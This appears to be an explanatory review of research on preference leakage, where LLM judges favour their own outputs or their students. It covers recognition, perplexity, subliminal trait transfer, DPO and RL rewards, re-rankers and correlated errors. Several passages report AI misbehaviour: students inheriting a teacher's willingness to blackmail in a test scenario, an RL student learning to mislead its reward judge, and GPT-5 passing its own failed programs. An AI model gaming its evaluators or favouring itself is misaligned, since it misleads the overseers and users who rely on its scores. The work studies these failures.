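A text might be favored because the judge recognizes its source. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed this explanation for self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after training on examples from 500 articles. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

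Panickssery and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the training had simply made the models write better summaries. They also labeled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries falsely labeled as their own on one of the two article collections. There was no clear reversal on the other collection or with Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and that a model could prefer its own text without recognizing it.

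Li and colleagues tested whether recognition could also explain preference leakage by asking each judge to identify its student's answers, either one at a time or in pairs.

| Judge | One answer at a time | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues describe these accuracies as close to random guessing. Gemini is the most informative case because it favored its own student most strongly but could not reliably identify that student's answers. LLaMA's 29.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it may have detected a difference between the students but attributed the answers to the wrong ones.

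The answers contain enough information to identify the student. Li and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, on labeled answers from three students. It assigned 82.4% of new answers to the right student, while guessing would get about a third right. Comparing it with the judges isn't quite fair, because the classifier learned from examples and the judges had none. Still, its accuracy shows that the three teachers influenced their students' answers in distinct ways.

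These marks can affect a score even if the judge can't identify their source. Suppose GPT-4o tends to end its answers with a short summary, and also scores answers half a point higher when they end that way. A student trained on GPT-4o's answers learns to add the summary and gains half a point when GPT-4o is the judge. GPT-4o would give the same half point to an unrelated model's answer with the same ending, so it could fully comply with an instruction to ignore authorship and still favor its student.

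Judges can also be wrong about how other models write. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), GPT-5 treated the phrase "not merely" mainly as a sign of Claude, but Gemini used it most often in the texts studied. A judge with such mistaken beliefs could not reliably favor related models on purpose.

Recognition may still matter when a judge reads its own text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found a link between recognition and self-preference in newer models. But sensitivity to familiar features could produce both. Panickssery and colleagues trained some models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models followed the same trend between recognition and preference. This is consistent with a shared cause, although it doesn't rule out that one directly affects the other.

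### Familiarity

One such shared cause could be how predictable a text is to the judge. Perplexity measures this. For an answer of T tokens, the judge's perplexity is

exp[−(1/T) Σ log P_J(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)],

where P_J is the probability that the judge itself would give each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the judge is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The sum is the same one that supervised fine-tuning minimizes, except that it uses the judge's probabilities instead of the student's.

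This connection explains why a student's answers should look familiar to its teacher. Averaged over the answers that a student writes to a prompt, the judge's total surprise is

E[−log P_J(y | x)] = H(P_S) + D(P_S ‖ P_J).

H(P_S) is the entropy of the student's answers, which measures how varied they are. D(P_S ‖ P_J) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the judge assigns every answer the same probability as the student does and grows as the two models differ. H(P_S) is the same for any two judges reading the same student's answers, so any difference in the judges' surprise comes from the divergence. Training on a teacher's answers brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, which should lower the teacher's surprise at the student's answers. A close relative of the teacher should show a similar effect.

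If judges also score predictable text higher, preference leakage follows. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether they do, using a public dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. They grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the human ones.

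Most of the six open models tested preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. This was true whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. For four of the six judges, an answer's chance of winning at a given perplexity difference was about the same in both cases. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models prefer their own text largely because it is the most familiar to them. In later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, perplexity also influenced the judges more than it influenced people.

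GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they had no direct evidence that familiarity explains its self-preference.

The evidence is also correlational, so judges may prefer predictable answers because they are clearer or more often correct. The comparison with people reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between perplexity and a judge's choices, about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for at most 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity.

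The answers of LLaMA 3.3's students should have been relatively familiar to it, yet it rated them lower against those of Gemini's students than GPT-4o did. Other preferences may have outweighed familiarity. Because LLaMA's weights are public, researchers could calculate its perplexity on every student's answers and test whether perplexity predicts the verdicts.

Chen and colleagues changed familiarity more directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same public collection of conversations. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The starting figures probably describe the base models, although the paper labels them as the instruction-tuned versions. It reports separate scores of 6.1 and 7.6 for the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained on different data.

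Training two models on the same text makes their answers more alike and may also lead them to reward similar things, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of familiarity. It also doesn't show that either judge became more neutral in general. After the training, each judge compared its own answers with those of a model trained on the same text. Both judges could still have favored that kind of text over a third model's answers, and this comparison would not have detected it.

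Larger judges showed less self-preference in the same study. The excess was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But large judges can still favor their own outputs. Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs passed specific tests, and a computer could verify the answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had.

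A judge's taste in prose cannot justify such errors. They may occur because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program misunderstands it again when grading. A student that learned the same misunderstanding from its teacher could also benefit, even if its style changed completely. This remains untested for students, since Pombal and colleagues studied models grading themselves and other models in their families.

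### Traits with no visible trace

Students can even acquire traits that their training text never mentions, which Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In one version, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers prompt the teacher by saying it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on these numbers sometimes names cats when asked about its favorite animal.

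*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews later work that traces trait transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stops the transfer. In the original experiments, transfer also required the student and teacher to share a base model.

That condition rules out the original form of subliminal learning as the source of Li and colleagues' main results, because GPT-4o and Gemini taught students that started as Mistral or Qwen models. Subliminal learning could still have contributed to the three-generation experiment, where a Mistral model taught another copy of Mistral.

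Studies from 2026 disagree about whether the condition always holds. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number sequences and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found transfer from Qwen to Gemma. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, had it produce off-topic data, and removed every mention of the name. After training on 100,000 examples, the Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. Preferences for animals and plants also transferred between families, but more weakly and with more noise.

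The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. When Dong and colleagues used a teacher and student from the same family, the intended animal stood out from all alternatives in only 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. The kind of data may matter too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Ordinary distillation meets this condition because its prompts cover many subjects.

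Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined traits in a more realistic setting. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 varied prompts, changing the teacher but not the prompts. Students of Gemini 3.1 Pro often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and they were more likely to commit blackmail in an artificial test scenario. Both traits depended largely on the teacher. Expressions of frustration after repeated criticism did not, so a student doesn't inherit all of its teacher's traits.

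About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with other models' answers removed the confusion about the year, but deleting these prompts had almost no effect. After the deletion, the student could still generalize from Gemini's remaining answers, whereas the replacement answers gave it examples of different behavior. Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different weights. For preference leakage, the results suggest that a developer could delete the most recognizable examples of a teacher's style and still train a student that writes in that style.

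Values can also pass through ordinary task data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers to agree with opposing groups on survey questions about politics and other subjects. The teachers then answered questions that tested knowledge, common sense or arithmetic, and students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on those answers. The students' opinions shifted toward their teachers' for every combination of student, task and subject. *Imprinting* (2026) found that willingness to accept harm transferred similarly, although one student, Granite-4.1-8B, showed little effect. Traits can also pass through a judge's preference labels and, in some settings, its reward scores.

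None of these studies measured whether a judge favors a student that shares its hidden traits. Researchers could test this by training a student on a teacher's number sequences, which contain no prose style, and having the teacher judge the student's ordinary answers. Inherited values could lead to favoritism more directly. A judge that leans toward one side of a political question may give a higher score to an answer with the same lean, and a student could have acquired that lean from the judge's answers to arithmetic problems. Rewriting the student's answer in a different style would not remove the opinion.

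## Students and judges trained on another model's verdicts

With DPO or reinforcement learning, a student can learn from another model's verdicts without training on any answers that model wrote. The formal definition of preference leakage doesn't quite cover these cases, because it describes a teacher that writes the training answers. But a model's verdicts reflect its preferences, so a student trained on enough of them could learn to write answers that the model would rate highly. Developers also use verdicts to train search engines and small judges, which can then pass on the same preferences.

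### Preference pairs

Li and colleagues compared three ways of learning from a teacher. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were both teachers and judges in all three tests, and the students were copies of Mistral-7B. The table gives the PLS in percent.

| Method | What the teacher supplied | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30,000 answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO | Verdicts on pairs of responses | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
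| In-context examples | Four answers, shown in the prompt | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

To build the DPO students, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on three instruction collections that they describe as human-written, so that it learned to follow instructions before either teacher influenced it. They then took two responses to each prompt in a sample from UltraFeedback and asked each teacher which was better. The teacher had to solve the problem itself, compare both responses with its own solution, and ignore their order and length. The researchers used DPO to train one student on GPT-4o's choices and another on Gemini's. In the in-context test, the model saw four of one teacher's answers in its prompt before writing its own, without any training on the teachers' outputs.

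The DPO score is less than a quarter of the SFT score, and part of it may be due to chance. The published significance tests cover only SFT students. They found that another pair's score of 7.4% on Arena-Hard was clearly above zero, so the DPO score of 7.7% on the same questions probably is too. The DPO score of 2.7% on AlpacaEval is less certain to be above zero, because the margin of error is about four points if the two judges disagree on 30% of the 805 questions. The negative in-context scores are also small enough to be noise.

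Li and colleagues explain the gap between SFT and DPO by citing research on data contamination, which found that training on pairs of responses makes a model memorize less. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their other results. The benchmark questions were not the training prompts, so a student could not win by repeating memorized answers. By their own account, small students memorize less but show more leakage, so less memorization should not reduce leakage.

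A simpler explanation is that the DPO students' training sets were much more alike than the SFT students'. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote different answers to every SFT prompt. If they judged the same pairs for DPO, the two training sets differed only where the teachers disagreed. If they agreed on 75% of the pairs, for example, three quarters of the examples would be identical.

The DPO objective also limits what a verdict can teach. For a prompt x with better answer y₊ and worse answer y₋, training minimizes

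−log σ(β[log(P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)) − log(P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x))]),

where P is the student's probability, P₀ is that of its frozen copy, β sets the strength of the training signal, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two answers counts, so features that both share largely cancel out. If neither response resembles Gemini's writing, Gemini's choices can't teach the student to write like Gemini, however much it would have liked such an answer.

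The comparison therefore changed both the training method and the material. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* comes closer to isolating the method. In this 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote several number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, judged them. The sequence that this instruction made most probable counted as better, and the one it made least probable counted as worse. Some students then learned from the better sequences through SFT, and others learned from the pairs through DPO. The researchers compared each student with one trained on reversed choices.

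For cats, the difference in preference between the two students was 13.3 points with DPO and 1.2 with SFT. For lions it was 13.2 and 2.3, and for pandas it was 1.4 with both methods. Neither method used text written by the judge, and DPO passed on at least as much of the judge's preference as SFT did. The comparison somewhat favors DPO, because its training sets had up to 30,000 examples and the SFT sets had 10,000. Even so, it suggests that the high SFT score in Li and colleagues' experiment came mainly from the teacher's text.

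If so, the 5.2% figure may underestimate leakage for some real training data. Suppose a developer asks GPT-4o to label pairs in which GPT-4o wrote one of the answers. Self-preference would make GPT-4o choose its own answer more often, and DPO would then train the student to write like GPT-4o as well as to follow its verdicts.

### Scores as reward

Reinforcement learning gives a judge's preferences a more direct route into the student. An SFT student copies its teacher's habits whether or not the teacher would reward them as a judge. In reinforcement learning, the student learns whatever scores well, including things the judge would never write. Some high-scoring answers appeal to the judge's taste, while others exploit its mistakes. To separate the two, write the score that judge J gives to answer y as

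S_J(y) = Q(y) + T_J(y) + e_J(y).

Here Q is the quality of the answer, T_J is what J adds or subtracts for taste, such as a preference for brief answers, and e_J is J's error about the quality. If the student only learns J's taste, T_J rises and Q stays about the same. Another judge's score may improve little, but the answers remain useful. If the student exploits J's errors, e_J rises and Q can fall. A second judge's score should then fall too, unless that judge makes the same errors.

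*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on tasks where no program can check the answer. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. These small judges then provided the reward for training three students, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Throughout training, both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the students' answers to a separate set of prompts.

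The first group of small judges gave scores without any written reasoning. Most of their students eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the same students rose at first and then fell, and all were low by the end. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Neither did penalizing the student for moving too far from its starting point.

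A second group of judges reasoned before scoring. Some were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and their students' scores kept rising with both judges. The others were trained only to match the scores, and their students' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell as before. The table shows how well four training judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement) and how their students ended up.

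| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Students' final scores with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will perform in training. The first two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well, as did the last two, but their students turned out very different. A test set contains answers that other models wrote before the training began. Training pushes the student toward answers that the judge scores too high, and these may be unlike any in the test set.

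Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers by a Llama student trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had consistently learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked, so its high scores were not a sign of good answers either. In the terms above, e_J had risen and Q had fallen, and gpt-oss-120b did not detect this because it made the same errors as the small judge, which had probably acquired them from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The student thus learned, through the small judge, to mislead a model whose scores and text it had never received. This resembles the indirect inheritance in the three-generation experiment.

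The same Llama student also did well with GPT-4.1 as judge, scoring 89.6% on the creative-writing questions of a newer version of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, this result doesn't show whether the errors are specific to one company's models or common to model judges. Scores from several other developers' judges would help answer that.

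A second judge is therefore a useful check only if it doesn't share the training judge's errors. In this study, gpt-oss-120b was not fully independent of the training judges, because they had learned from its scores. An unrelated judge might have detected the decline earlier, and also in the students that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

The scores alone can't distinguish a training judge's harmless preferences from its mistakes, because the study defines quality as whatever gpt-oss-120b prefers. If a training judge harmlessly preferred brief answers and gpt-oss-120b did not, that would count as an error. Only reading the answers showed that some students were exploiting real mistakes. The study also doesn't measure whether a judge favors the student it trained over one trained by another judge. Repeating the two-student design with rewards in place of written answers would measure this. The bias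 could be larger than with DPO, because the student can keep adjusting its answers to the judge.

A judge's scores may also pass on preferences unrelated to the answers being scored. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tested this in 2026 with small Llama and Qwen students that wrote invented words or numbers. A judge that preferred one animal to another scored these texts, and the student's own preference shifted toward the judge's in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The effects were small. The relative likelihood of naming one animal rather than the other differed by about 2% to 18% between students whose judges preferred different animals. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger, 8-billion-parameter model.

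Hidden transfer of this kind probably explains little of the 5.2% that Li and colleagues found with DPO, because their teachers were unrelated to Mistral and stated their choices in words. The main results in both animal-preference experiments relied on the exact probability the judge assigned to each text. When the judge in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* had to name the better sequence instead, the effect became weaker and inconsistent, and some students moved away from the judge's preference.

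### Search engines

Search researchers use the term "circularity" for grading a system with the model that trained it. A search engine usually works in two stages. A fast method first collects perhaps a hundred documents that might match a query, and a slower model called a re-ranker then sorts them by relevance. To train and test re-rankers, researchers need labels for how relevant each document is to each query. People used to provide these labels, but language models now provide many of them.

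Suppose a judge scores each document's relevance with a function f, and a re-ranker has learned to predict f perfectly. The re-ranker sorts the documents by f, which is the best possible order by the judge's standard, so it gets full marks even if people would have chosen a very different order. A re-ranker that matched human opinion perfectly would score lower wherever the judge and people disagreed.

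Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, describe circularity as a loop that amplifies the judge's existing biases. They also report that one team designed its entry for a 2024 search competition around the publicly known model judge. The entry came 5th when the model graded it and 28th when people did.

Balog and colleagues tested a related problem in their own experiments, whether model judges favor re-rankers built on language models. They used passages and human relevance labels from search competitions in 2019 and 2020. BM25, a conventional word-matching formula, first retrieved 100 passages per query. Several re-rankers then sorted these passages, and the researchers created a "perfect" order by sorting them by their human labels. The table gives NDCG@10 scores for the 43 queries from 2019. NDCG@10 rates the relevance of the top ten results, gives more weight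 to higher positions, and reaches 1 for the best possible order.

| Ranking method | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing passages in pairs | 0.734 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |

The perfect order is far better than either re-ranker according to the human labels, but both Gemini judges rank the re-rankers above it. Balog and colleagues interpret this reversal as a strong bias toward re-rankers based on language models.

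Part of the reversal comes from how the perfect order was constructed. It follows one set of human labels exactly, including any mistakes, and gets its top score from those same labels. Any judge that disagrees with some of the labels will tend to rate it lower, and a second group of people might too. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it uses neither a language model nor the human labels. The Gemini re-ranker leads BM25 by 0.241 under the human labels and by 0.235 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, so this judge shows no extra favor. The lead is somewhat larger, at 0.272, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge, which is the same model as the re-ranker.

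The comparison with FLAN-UL2 is more informative about lineage, because both re-rankers used the same method with different models. The human labels showed no significant difference between them in either year, but Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the Gemini re-ranker significantly higher in both. On the 2020 queries, FLAN-UL2 scored 0.019 higher under the human labels, while the Gemini re-ranker scored 0.016 higher with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 0.028 higher with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This looks like self-preference and family preference, though the differences are small. FLAN-UL2 is also a Google model, so a re-ranker from another developer would have been a better baseline.

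The favoritism doesn't seem to come from the passages' writing style. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the new versions as more relevant. Style has less chance to influence the judge here than in Li and colleagues' experiments with chat answers, because the re-rankers only sort passages that someone else wrote. A judge and a re-ranker can still favor the same passages if they assess relevance by similar criteria, which rewriting the text would not change.

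Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, examined this shared idea of relevance more directly by turning eight re-rankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families into judges. A re-ranker normally gives each document a number or answers "true" or "false", so the researchers converted its output into a label of relevant or irrelevant. Each judge then graded BM25 and all eight re-rankers, including itself. The judges generally ranked themselves first and other members of their family next. For example, the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put itself first and the 13-billion version second, and the larger judge did the reverse.

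The design almost guarantees that a re-ranker places first when it is also the judge. The measure was average precision, which is highest when every relevant document comes before every irrelevant one. A re-ranker sorts documents by its own score and, as a judge, labels those above a cutoff relevant. Its own list therefore always puts the relevant documents first, as long as it labels every document in the list. This is the purest case of the circularity argument, but it doesn't show whether the judge is poor. These judges matched or outperformed a leading judge based on GPT-4o in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons with human labels.

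The second place that judges give to models in their own family is more informative, because the design doesn't require it. Models in a family share a training method and similar base models, which probably leads them to make similar mistakes. Shared training data alone doesn't explain the pattern. All eight re-rankers learned from the same public collection of queries and passages, but the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's families well and Rank1 poorly. They sometimes put Rank1 close to BM25, although by the 2019 human labels the smallest Rank1 model scored 0.402 and BM25 scored 0.248. Rank1's true lead may be larger, because about 15% of that model's top ten results had no human label.

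Unlike the other two families, Rank1 reasons before answering, and it learned to do so from text generated by DeepSeek's R1. Either difference could explain its low ratings. Meng and colleagues emphasize the reasoning and describe the pattern as a bias of non-reasoning judges against a reasoning family.

Neither study trained a re-ranker on a model's relevance labels and then had the same model grade it. Researchers could test this directly by training two re-rankers, each on a different model's labels, and having both models grade both re-rankers. Comparing the grades with human labels would then show how much of each model's preference for its own re-ranker was deserved.

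### Small judges trained on a large model's evaluations

In the cases so far, a judge's verdicts trained the model that it later graded. Verdicts can also train a new judge, which may then favor the model that supplied them. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu et al., 2025) calls this teacher preference bias and defines it as a small judge choosing its teacher's answers much more often than those answers are better.

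Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's evaluations from two public datasets, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection. Each example contains a question, two answers, GPT-4's written feedback and a label for the better answer. GPT-4 had also written many of the answers, so its evaluations could be biased toward its own writing. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluate the same pairs and trained other copies of Mistral on those evaluations.

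The test for bias used pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written the worse one on purpose, for example by going off topic or including factual errors, and another model had written the better one. A judge that favors GPT-4's writing will choose the worse answer more often and so have lower accuracy.

The written feedback and the labels could each teach this preference. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, so the two training sets differed only in their feedback. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent.

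| Training data | Examples used | Judge trained by GPT-3.5 | Judge trained by GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | Same label | 23.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4 | 25.3 | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection | Same label | 32.0 | 24.7 | 7.3 |

The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts did worse in all four comparisons. With the full AutoJ data, it chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer 82% of the time. Even when the labels were identical, a clear difference remained on both datasets, which is good evidence that some of the bias comes from the written feedback. In one case that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's feedback praised qualities typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations. A judge trained on such feedback rewarded an off-topic answer for its vivid and knowledgeable writing.

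The evidence that labels also contribute is weaker. Liu and colleagues infer this because the difference shrinks once the labels are identical, but it shrinks only on AutoJ-pairwise and grows on Preference Collection. Even on AutoJ-pairwise, removing the labels on which the two teachers disagreed barely changed the bias of the judge trained by GPT-4, which went from 18.2% to 18.0%. The difference shrank because the judge trained by GPT-3.5 got worse. The remaining labels could still be biased if GPT-3.5 also tends to favor GPT-4's answers, which the filtering wouldn't detect.

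All of these judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral scored only 32.2% before any of this training, so even a judge that had not learned from GPT-4's evaluations often preferred the bad answers. This makes it harder to attribute the errors to lineage. Training on GPT-4's feedback may have taught the judge to favor rich, confident prose from any source. Adding deliberately bad answers by Claude or Gemini to the test would show whether the judge is especially lenient toward GPT-4.

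Another result does fit an explanation based on lineage. Liu and colleagues also trained a judge on AutoJ evaluations by Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached 36.0%, better than the untrained model. The judge trained by this unrelated model therefore scored higher than the one trained by GPT-4's older relative (26.9%), which scored higher than the one trained by GPT-4 itself (18.2%). This order is what one would expect if a judge learned to favor its teacher and, to a lesser degree, its teacher's family. It could also be a coincidence, because there were only three teachers and they differ in many other ways.

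An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the judge trained on GPT-4's AutoJ evaluations agreed with people 58.3% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's. The lead was larger on Preference Collection, 58.5% to 53.8%. GPT-4 was a strong model for its time and its answers usually deserved to win, so a judge's bias toward them can lead it to the better answer. An evaluator who chose between the two judges by accuracy would have picked the more biased one. Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that uses a second model to revise the training data.

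The test used GPT-4's own answers, so it doesn't show directly how such a judge treats GPT-4's students. A student that has learned to write with the same depth and confidence would probably benefit too. That would matter to anyone who replaces GPT-4 with a small open judge to grade GPT-4's students fairly, since the new judge may have learned its standards from GPT-4's evaluations.

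## Audits of existing models with partly known histories

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the teacher, the student and the training data. In an audit, they study models that developers have already released and look for patterns in the models each judge favors. This is more realistic, because released models have usually gone through several rounds of training on data from many sources. It also lets researchers study dozens of models at once.

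Outsiders rarely know a released model's full lineage. An auditor therefore has to use indirect evidence, such as how often two models make the same mistakes or whether they come from the same developer, or else study one of the few models whose teacher is publicly known.

### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Two strong models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they are similar. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much more two models agree than would be expected by chance given their accuracy.

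They started from an older measure called error consistency, which is based on how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match in this way on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Error consistency subtracts this expected figure from the observed one and divides the result by its maximum possible value.

Goel and colleagues made two changes. If both models are wrong but choose different answers, their measure treats this as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that barely prefers one answer doesn't count the same as one that is certain. They call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions it is

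CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1).

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are their average probabilities for the correct option, and n is the number of options. The sum in c_obs is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities.

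Suppose two models each put an average of 60% probability on the correct answer to questions with ten options. Independent models would agree 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 37.8% of the time. If these two agree 60% of the time, their CAPA is (0.6 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) = 0.36. A CAPA of zero would mean they agree no more than independent models do.

The experiment used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 fields. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers provided each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, without seeing a reference solution.

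Judges gave higher scores to the models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 and was clearly positive for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Much of the 0.84 correlation could arise without bias. A strong judge makes few mistakes, so accurate models tend to resemble it more than weak ones do, and they also deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma judges. Squaring these figures gives the share of the remaining variation in scores associated with similarity, 12% to 42%.

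The partial correlation was lower for larger judges in the Qwen and Llama families. For Qwen, it fell from 0.60 with 7 billion parameters to 0.42 with 72 billion, and for Llama 3.1, from 0.65 with 8 billion to 0.45 with 70 billion.

This is the main evidence that judges favor models outside their own families. The 39 models include the judges' relatives, which probably account for many of the most similar pairs, so the evidence would be stronger without them. The control for accuracy is also imperfect because it relies on multiple-choice answers, while the judges read free text. Some models may be better at one format than the other, and if similar models share the same strength, their scores would still rise together after the adjustment.

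A judge doesn't need any taste for a model's writing to produce this pattern. Without a reference solution, it marks an answer by what it believes to be true, so a candidate that shares the judge's false belief gets credit for a wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect by using the judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key, which leaves no prose to judge. The candidate's score then exceeds its true accuracy by

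P(both wrong, same answer) − P(candidate right, judge wrong).

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and the candidate answers 5 of those correctly and 15 incorrectly. If the candidate gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9 of those 15, it gains 9 undeserved points and loses 5 deserved ones, so its score is 4 points too high. If a model more closely related to the judge shared 13 of the 15 wrong answers, its score would be 8 points too high.

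Judges in this study generally overrated candidates weaker than themselves, and some overrated models from their own company by especially large amounts. The judges underrated stronger candidates because a judge can't give credit for an answer outside its own knowledge.

Rewriting answers in a neutral style reduced the bias in Li and colleagues' training experiments, but it would not reduce a bias that comes from shared mistakes. The two biases also differ in where they appear. Li and colleagues' bias scores were lowest in mathematics, while Goel and colleagues found clear favoritism on questions with definite answers.

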